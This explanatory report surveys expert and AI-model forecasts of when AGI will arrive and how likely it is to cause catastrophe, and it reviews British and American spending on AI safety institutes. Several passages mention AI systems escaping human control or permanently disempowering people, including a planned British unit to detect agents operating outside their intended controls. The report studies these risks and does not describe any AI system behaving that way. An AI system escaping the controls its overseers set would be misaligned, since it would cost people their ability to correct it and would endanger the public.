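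Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. His median estimate was at one point around 2031, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review of a forecasting survey. Epoch AI contrasts him with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. Both follow the technology closely, so knowing current systems well is not enough to settle the date.

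The heads of the leading AI companies also expect rapid progress, but their predictions help them raise money. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has less to gain commercially. He said in a TED talk that researchers had expected AI of this kind in decades or centuries, but that "it might be just in a few years" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

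The earliest estimate comes from a small Cybernews poll, in which 22% of researchers said that AGI, loosely defined, already exists.

### The chance of extinction or lasting loss of control

The median ESPAI estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% in the 2023 round to 10% in the 2024 round. Portfolio.hu reports a mean of 18.3% for 2024. Across 1,489 answers to that question and two variants of it, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

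Researchers seem somewhat more worried than they were, but not twice as worried, even though the median doubled. A small shift in opinion could have doubled it, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. The median stays at 5% until just over half of respondents give a higher figure, and then it can jump to 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents had already given at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it used four wordings that year, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3% between the two rounds.

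Assuming that HLMI would exist, the median respondent to the 2016 survey gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, the same as in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also reports that the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI's arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty years. When asked about the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which self-improving machines rapidly leave people far behind, 29% thought it likely to be broadly correct and 50% thought it unlikely. Many researchers therefore saw some risk of catastrophe without accepting the best-known account of how it might happen.

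Most researchers also expect AI to do more good than harm. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% did. In 2023, 68% of ESPAI respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad, yet 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Someone can consistently hold both views, just as a patient can agree to an operation that will probably help her but has a 5% chance of killing her.

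### Catastrophes with a stated death toll

LEAP's question about catastrophe is narrower than ESPAI's, and its experts give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' overall median estimates of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so they consider AI a large part of the total risk.

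The median expert attributes 67% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if it progresses rapidly up to 2030, and about 30% if it progresses slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panelists who gave higher shares think AI is becoming so involved in everything else that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while those who gave lower shares think other dangers are also substantial. Panelists also disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first.

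The median expert gives a 62% chance that a smaller AI accident will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. If one happens, the median estimate is a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the medians, with the same caution as before, gives a chance of about 31% by 2035. Panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

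The median expert also gave even odds that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

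The institute has since put similar questions to AI models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, takes the median of forecasts by four leading systems. The median chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity is 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are more than twice those of the human experts. The models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The forecast for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high when each model assumed that AI capabilities would advance faster over the next six months than it expected. The human panelists also associated faster progress with more danger.

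The reason to take these forecasts seriously is that one AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the benchmark consists of questions whose answers the institute can check, and nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100. The models have probably also learned from published human forecasts, so their answers are not fully independent.

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, give a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will result from a failure of AI. They give a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. Applying that 30% to the LEAP experts' 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people gives about a 1.5% chance of near-extinction through AI by 2100. The calculation mixes two groups of forecasters and is only a rough illustration,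 but it shows why the experts' estimate should be a good deal lower for near-extinction than for 800 million deaths.

### The MIT panel's higher figures

The 272 experts in the MIT study gave much higher probabilities because they were judging far smaller disasters. They gave their ratings in three rounds in late 2025. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release about the study, reports that they made two estimates for each risk, one assuming that current trends would continue and the other assuming reasonable, cost-effective precautions. The finding that 18 of the 24 risks were more than 10% likely to become catastrophic assumes that current trends continue.

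The researchers warn against combining these figures because the categories overlap and one kind of harm may lead to another. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 described the same disaster, it would be 10%. A cyberattack made possible by a new dangerous capability would count under both headings, so the overall chance is somewhere between these extremes, but the individual ratings aren't enough to determine where.

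The panel judged that precautions would help, but not enough. IDM reports that with cost-effective measures in place, 13 of the 18 risks that had been above 10% fell to 10% or below, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%. The five that stayed above 10% were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. Unemployment and environmental damage could reach the study's threshold without any machine escaping human control, so the results should not be read as estimates of the danger from AGI.

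Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, said that people would treat risks at this level as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison is imperfect because engineers in those industries can draw on records of actual failures, while the panel relied on judgment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other governing bodies. The researchers defined responsibility to include the skills and resources to deal with a risk as well as the duty to do so.

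### Warnings from individual researchers

In September 2026, several well-known researchers gave higher estimates over much shorter periods. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* in Tom's Hardware. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of this within a decade did not seem unreasonable. According to IBTimes Australia, he added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

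Some prominent figures avoid such percentages. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, said he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. This claim is conditional, so his overall probability also depends on how likely he thinks it is that someone will build such AI.

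Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put his "p(doom)", a loose term for the probability that AI leads to disaster, at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as an estimate of human extinction within the next few decades, but he may have had a wider range of outcomes in mind.

The gap between Hinton's 10% and the LEAP experts' median of 2% by 2050 reflects a difference of opinion as well as definition, since the death of all humans by 2036 would also meet LEAP's definition of a catastrophe. A median of 2% is still compatible with many panelists thinking the danger is far greater. Journalists report the views of people who are famous or alarmed, so a handful of such statements can't show what the typical researcher thinks, but they do show that some of the people who know the technology best consider the danger serious and close.

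The table lists the main group estimates by what each group was asked.

| Group and date | Event | Deadline | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
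| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| MIT panel, late 2025 | At least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

Most of the differences follow from the second and third columns. ESPAI sets no deadline and includes disempowerment, in which people might survive but permanently lose control of their future. LEAP counts only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, so it excludes later catastrophes and disempowerment without those deaths. The columns don't explain the gap between the safety leaders and ESPAI's respondents. The leaders gave the higher figure despite having a deadline because they think the danger is greater.

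### A small main worry and a large perceived risk

Portfolio.hu reports that in a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This figure can't be compared directly with ESPAI's 10%, because the two questions measure different things. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction may also think it is nearly certain to spread false information, and name that as her main concern.

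ESPAI's respondents answered similarly. In the 2024 round, 83% said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Fewer said so about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%) or AI that causes a catastrophe (43%). Yet the same group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%.

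Asking for a single main concern also spreads the answers thinly. When the MIT panel's members could each name three concerns out of 24, the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, received only 26.8%. With one choice and no list to prompt them, people will mostly name problems they already see. The 3% result is therefore poor evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is, though it is good evidence of what they think about most and may help explain why few of them campaign for protection against extinction.

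In the 2024 ESPAI round, 72% of researchers wanted more research on AI safety, or much more. They agreed far less about slowing AI down. When AI Impacts asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown from 5% to 9%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the difference does not prove that opinion has shifted.

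### Where the forecasts agree

Few of these groups consider AGI improbable within the next few decades. LEAP has one of the strictest definitions and one of the latest dates, but its experts still give AGI a roughly 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and about 40% by 2050. ESPAI's respondents give even odds of HLMI by 2042, and the safety leaders expect AGI sooner still. The main exception is ESPAI's question about occupations, for which respondents give even odds only by 2098.

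An official who dismisses AGI as something for the next century therefore can't cite the typical expert in support. Expert estimates offer more support for dismissing an early catastrophe. LEAP's experts put the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at only 0.3%, which a government that looks no further ahead than the next election might reasonably call unlikely. Their estimate for the whole century is about seventeen times as high, or roughly 5%.

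## Why the estimates differ and how past ones have done

Some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive disappears once forecasters agree on a definition, but much of it remains. In a RAND review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues note that researchers with the same background, employer and data can still disagree widely. They trace the remaining disagreement to different views on whether present methods can produce AGI, how much AI can speed up its own development, and how long capable machines take to change an economy. Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers checked and revised it.

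### Extending the trend

The case for an early date starts from trends that researchers have measured for years. Since 2010, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year. Models improve predictably with more computing power and data, a pattern known as a scaling law that has held over several orders of magnitude.

METR's tests show the trend in more practical terms. One of its measures is the length of the longest task, in hours of human professional time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. (The LEAP forecasts used a stricter version that requires 80%.) From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. If a model can now manage tasks of h hours and the length doubles every d months, then after m months it will manage tasks of h × 2^(m/d) hours. Going from one hour to a 40-hour week takes a little over five doublings, or about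 three years at that pace. Using evidence up to February 2026, Sarma and colleagues projected that AI could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s, or as early as late 2026 if a recent acceleration continued.

Another model, built by Ajeya Cotra in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computation a brain performs and projects when developers could afford to train a system on that scale. Her median date for AGI was around 2050. Computing power and training efficiency then grew faster than she had assumed, and calculations with newer figures give dates around 2030. The model's weak point is its reliance on the brain, because estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude and nobody has shown that matching it would be enough for general intelligence.

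Simple extrapolation also leaves out the possibility that progress will accelerate as AI takes over part of AI research and better systems help build their successors. Tom Davidson modeled this in 2023 and found that, under a wide range of assumptions, AI might go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing researchers within a few years.

The main reply is that the slowest part of research limits its overall speed. Suppose AI did 80% of a team's work instantly, but people still needed as long as before for the other 20%. The team would work five times as fast, and further improvement in the automated part would add nothing. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about such limits in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven raised computing power as a possible constraint, since experiments need it however clever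 the experimenter is. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and they often expected the deciding to be harder to automate.

People who expect rapid acceleration answer that capable systems would find ways around these bottlenecks. Outsiders cannot easily check who is right, because AI companies keep the most useful records private and their staff have reasons to emphasize how much AI already contributes.

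### Whether present methods are enough

Many skeptics think that current systems lack something that more data and computing power won't supply. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they have no internal model of the world and can't plan. Others point out that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers may run out of high-quality public text written by people, and it is unclear how far text generated by models can replace it. Some skeptics go further and argue that current systems also can't invent the methods that would replace them. If they are right, automating research wouldn't bring AGI by the early dates.

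The best-known evidence that researchers share these doubts is a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The society published the resulting report in March 2025 under its outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). TechSpot reported that 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. More than 60% also saw a role for symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and concepts, in any system that approaches human reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

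The AAAI survey asked whether scaling up current methods would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive, though people often read the result as a forecast that AGI is far away. A researcher can think that scaling won't be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea within ten years. LeCun himself said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. The AAAI result is therefore compatible with ESPAI's estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042.

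AI has improved a great deal since the AAAI report. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. That spring, METR's 80% measure for the best model doubled to about three hours.

These results count against anyone who expected progress to stall soon after the survey. They don't show that the 76% were wrong, because besides adding data and computing power, developers trained models to reason step by step and gave them tools. Supporters of scaling regard these as small additions to the current approach, while a skeptic could call them the kind of new idea that was missing. Sarma and colleagues suggest a better test, which is whether training runs costing $10 billion or more bring large improvements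 on unfamiliar problems with many steps. Both sides expect scores on ordinary benchmarks to keep rising.

### Real work and slow adoption

A high test score may overstate how useful a system is. In a randomized trial, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Some test scores are also inflated because models have seen the questions in training. When researchers removed one answer option from questions in MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time.

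Uneven performance matters for the date of AGI because most definitions require a system to do nearly everything well. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on which fields remain. Both experiments are good evidence that test scores and usefulness can differ, but weaker evidence of how much they differ now, because companies have since replaced the tools used in them.

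Economists add that even very capable machines may spread slowly. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, because they had to be reorganized to benefit from it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but opening an account is much easier than rebuilding a company around a new technology. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect late economic effects but not late HLMI, because ESPAI's respondents estimate only when the machines will be feasible.

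### Company researchers and academics

Field and colleagues found that people's views on how AI will progress often varied with where they worked. In August and September 2025, they spoke to seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. The academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more skeptical of explosive progress.

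The academics doubted the speed of self-improvement more than its possibility. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Company researchers attributed the divide to their experience of watching systems overcome one supposed limit after another. Their managers also encouraged them to discuss what might come next. Academics said that their profession rewards criticism and that its members remember decades of broken promises. One said colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot. The companies' optimism could also arise because people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them, or because the companies need to impress investors. Each of these explanations would produce the same divide, so the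 divide doesn't show which group is right.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the proportion who gave each answer. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. One researcher developed the categories alone, and an AI model sorted many of the answers into them.

### What economists disagree about

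*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that economists disagree less about how fast AI will improve than about what will happen to the economy if it does. The survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, covered 69 economists and 52 people working at AI companies or in AI policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

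On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Their median forecast for annual growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if progress was rapid. For the five years to 2050, the median forecast under rapid progress was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among the AI specialists.

To find where the disagreement lay, the researchers combined everyone's forecasts into one distribution and split its variance. If Y is economic growth and S is the scenario, then

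Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is how much the expected outcome differs between scenarios. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis, then split each term into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement among them. The table gives the results for economists.

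| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty within scenarios | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists' disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth in 2030 is about fifty times as large as their disagreement about which level will arrive. Most of the variance, though, comes from the uncertainty that individual economists express about their own forecasts.

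The economists disagree about the pace of AI. A quarter gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But this hardly affects their growth forecasts, because they expect even rapid progress to have a modest effect. For example, if two economists give it 6.7% and 20%, and both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it, their overall forecasts are 2.46% and 2.58%. The disagreement would matter much more if both expected 30% growth from rapid progress, as some writers think possible. Their forecasts would then be about 4.2% and 7.9%.

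The result therefore depends on who is asked. Cunningham (2025) had earlier concluded that people disagree mainly about the future of AI and not about the economics, and this could still be true of a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues also concede that respondents may have imagined different AI systems when they read the same scenario, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. Their study measures forecasts of growth and employment, so it can't explain why one expert expects AGI in 2033 and another in 2060.

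### Early predictions of human-level AI

So far, the only AGI forecasts that can be scored are those whose dates have passed. In a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI, Armstrong and Sotala (2015) found that those made by experts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasters tended to expect human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Sarma and colleagues caution that the evidence for this pattern is limited. Most early predictions were informal, and forecasters seldom defined what they were predicting.

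ESPAI's results don't closely follow the old pattern of placing HLMI about 20 years ahead. If they did, the forecast date would have moved later with each survey. Instead, the wait shrank from 45 years in the 2016 round to 18 in the 2024 round. The newest forecast does fall in the range where many earlier predictions failed, which is a reason for caution but has no bearing on the evidence behind the forecast.

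### Short-term forecasts and what happened

Forecasts about the near future can be compared with results. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists between June and October 2022, and 38 of its questions had been resolved by mid-2025, as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened on four questions about AI. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

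| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four mistakes are related, because anyone who failed to foresee how much language models would improve was likely to make all of them.

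The forecasters overestimated progress in two other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median specialist expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

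Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. This gives some support to the method behind early AGI dates, but the support is limited because the formulas did well partly by predicting that rare events would not happen and that slow-moving quantities would continue as before.

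Forecasters did better in the 2025 survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI compared the median answers of the survey's 421 participants with the results at the end of the year.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
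| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The participants' forecasts were nearly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the last error. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59% of them.

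They did worse on events outside the benchmarks. Revenue was almost double their forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they had predicted. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did so within the year. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

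The participants in this survey expected HLMI unusually early, half of them by 2030 and 90% by 2040. They still underestimated revenue, which suggests that enthusiasm about AI doesn't guarantee high forecasts of its commercial success.

LEAP's forecasts may also have been too low, since by May 2026 METR's 80% measure had nearly reached the median expert's forecast for the end of the year.

### From a short-term miss to a distant date

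To count as evidence that experts' AGI dates are too late, a benchmark score above their forecasts must be more likely if AGI is near than if it is distant.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that AGI will arrive by 2040, and then learns that AI has reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in 2025. Say she thinks this result had a 20% chance if AGI arrives by 2040 and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The result is four times as likely in the first case, so her odds become four to one, or 80%. If she thinks it had a 10% chance either way, her forecast should stay at 50%, however surprised she is.

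The disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil shows that the second case can happen. According to Epoch AI, the crucial difference between them is how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward HLMI, not how quickly the scores will rise. A benchmark result that both expect can't show which of them is right about AGI.

The AI Digest results were similar. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. The year's results gave little reason to prefer either group's dates. They also can't test a forecast of 2070, because hardly anyone in the survey expected HLMI that late.

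In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so we can't find the right estimate of catastrophic risk by asking whoever did best on the resolved questions. The XPT also has questions that resolve in 2030, which will let us check whether the correlation is still weak when accuracy is measured over a longer period.

The misses are still relevant. Someone who expected AGI late because they believed AI couldn't solve Olympiad problems until the 2030s should certainly move their date earlier, though someone who expected it late because of slow progress in robotics has less reason to.

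### Why the dates keep moving earlier

ESPAI's date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round since the first. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus also moved earlier, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others.

One reading is that forecasters are learning. Each year that passes without AGI is by itself a reason to move the date later. A forecaster who gives AGI the same chance every year should push her median back by a year for each year without it. Evidence of progress has to outweigh this effect to justify an earlier date.

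The other reading is that forecasters react to news. ESPAI's largest move, 13 years by the dates AI Impacts first published, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. Prediction markets also tend to move quickly after major model releases. A forecaster who uses evidence well can't expect her own probabilities to move in a particular direction. If she knows that next year's news will probably convince her that AGI is more likely by 2040, she should raise her estimate now. A long run of moves in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters were too slow to adjust. But ESPAI has moved only three times, each time toward earlier dates. If each move was equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of bias. Even if forecasters were biased, they may since have corrected or overcorrected, so we can't assume that the next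 move will also be toward an earlier date.

Sarma and colleagues rate the shift toward earlier dates as a robust signal because surveys, markets and computing models all show it, but they give any specific year a low rating. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they will be. Even that independence is doubtful because, as they point out, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. A single impressive model can also change survey answers, market prices and modelers' assumptions within a few months.

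If forecasters are learning, their dates should also move later when progress disappoints. Some forecasters have done this. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. ESPAI's combined date has not moved later in any round so far.

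## What is spent on AI risk and on other catastrophes

By October 2025, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) had moved its published estimate for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2061 to 2047. That month, the British government planned a nearly flat budget of about £60 million a year until 2030 for its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Mint calls AISI the world's best-funded agency of its kind. Its American counterpart has about an eighth as much money.

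Global spending on AI risk is hard to total because governments, philanthropists and companies count different things and sometimes fund the same projects.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In its research plans to 2030, the science and technology ministry that runs AISI allotted the institute £66 million for the fiscal year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). According to a note to the plans, the money will "maintain current operations", but annual funding falls by about 9% even before inflation.

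In June 2025 the government announced £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This is the total for the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £60 million a year. Mint describes it as money the institute "got" in 2025, alongside its annual budget of about £66 million, so a reader could easily conclude that AISI received £306 million in one year. The £240 million is about 0.4% of what the ministry plans to spend on research and development over the four years. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, gets six times as much from the same budget.

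The plan changed after a year, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI on October 24, 2026, equal to half the four-year total. It didn't specify which years the money covers. Spread evenly over the three fiscal years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year. Spent in a single year, it would triple the budget for that year only. The announcement does specify a period for a smaller item, £23 million from HM Treasury over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects.

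Press totals for the package range from £600 million to more than £700 million, mainly because the government announced it in two stages. The sums in the Treasury's October 24 release add up to £621 million, and the head of the trade association techUK called the package a "£600m+ package". Four days later the Chancellor, John Healey, added several items in his Budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the total at over £700 million. The additions included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls.

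techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists £140 million for backing British AI companies and buying their products, and more than £120 million for spreading the use of AI. Neither figure is for AI safety, though parts of the package concern security.

| Item | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI models and researching their risks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Finding AI agents that escape control, and responding |
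| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing treatments, partly with AI |
| Cyber defenses | £154 million | Finding and fixing weaknesses in infrastructure and public services |

The last figure comes from the Budget, as quoted in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). It matches the sum of three items that Koopman lists: £70 million for a center that looks for vulnerabilities, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £24 million for hospitals, schools and local authorities.

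The first two rows, £160 million in all, are for work on the behavior of AI systems. All four rows total £479 million, but much of the other £319 million would be useful even if AI stopped improving. Hospitals need protection from hackers whether or not the hackers use AI. The biosecurity initiative's main project is a new laboratory, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes as a defense against a wide range of biological risks, "including those enabled by advances in AI". This money belongs in a total for preparedness against an AI disaster, but not in a total for what Britain spends on keeping AI systems under control.

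### The American center

Congress appropriated up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November 2026, the center's name had changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

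Comparisons with Britain depend on what they count. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer counts about $15 million for the American center this year, including half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, $10 million is an eighth of AISI's £60 million, and £66 million is almost six times $15 million, so the two reports don't conflict. Neither ratio appears to include the extra £120 million.

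The center's public output has fallen further than its budget. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It kept testing models internally. Associated Press reported in November that the center was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. In April, the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. AI companies and other governments therefore get less from the center's $10 million than they did a year earlier, though the US government may get as much.

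Congress has considered giving the center more money. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. The bill would allow up to $120 million over those six years, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

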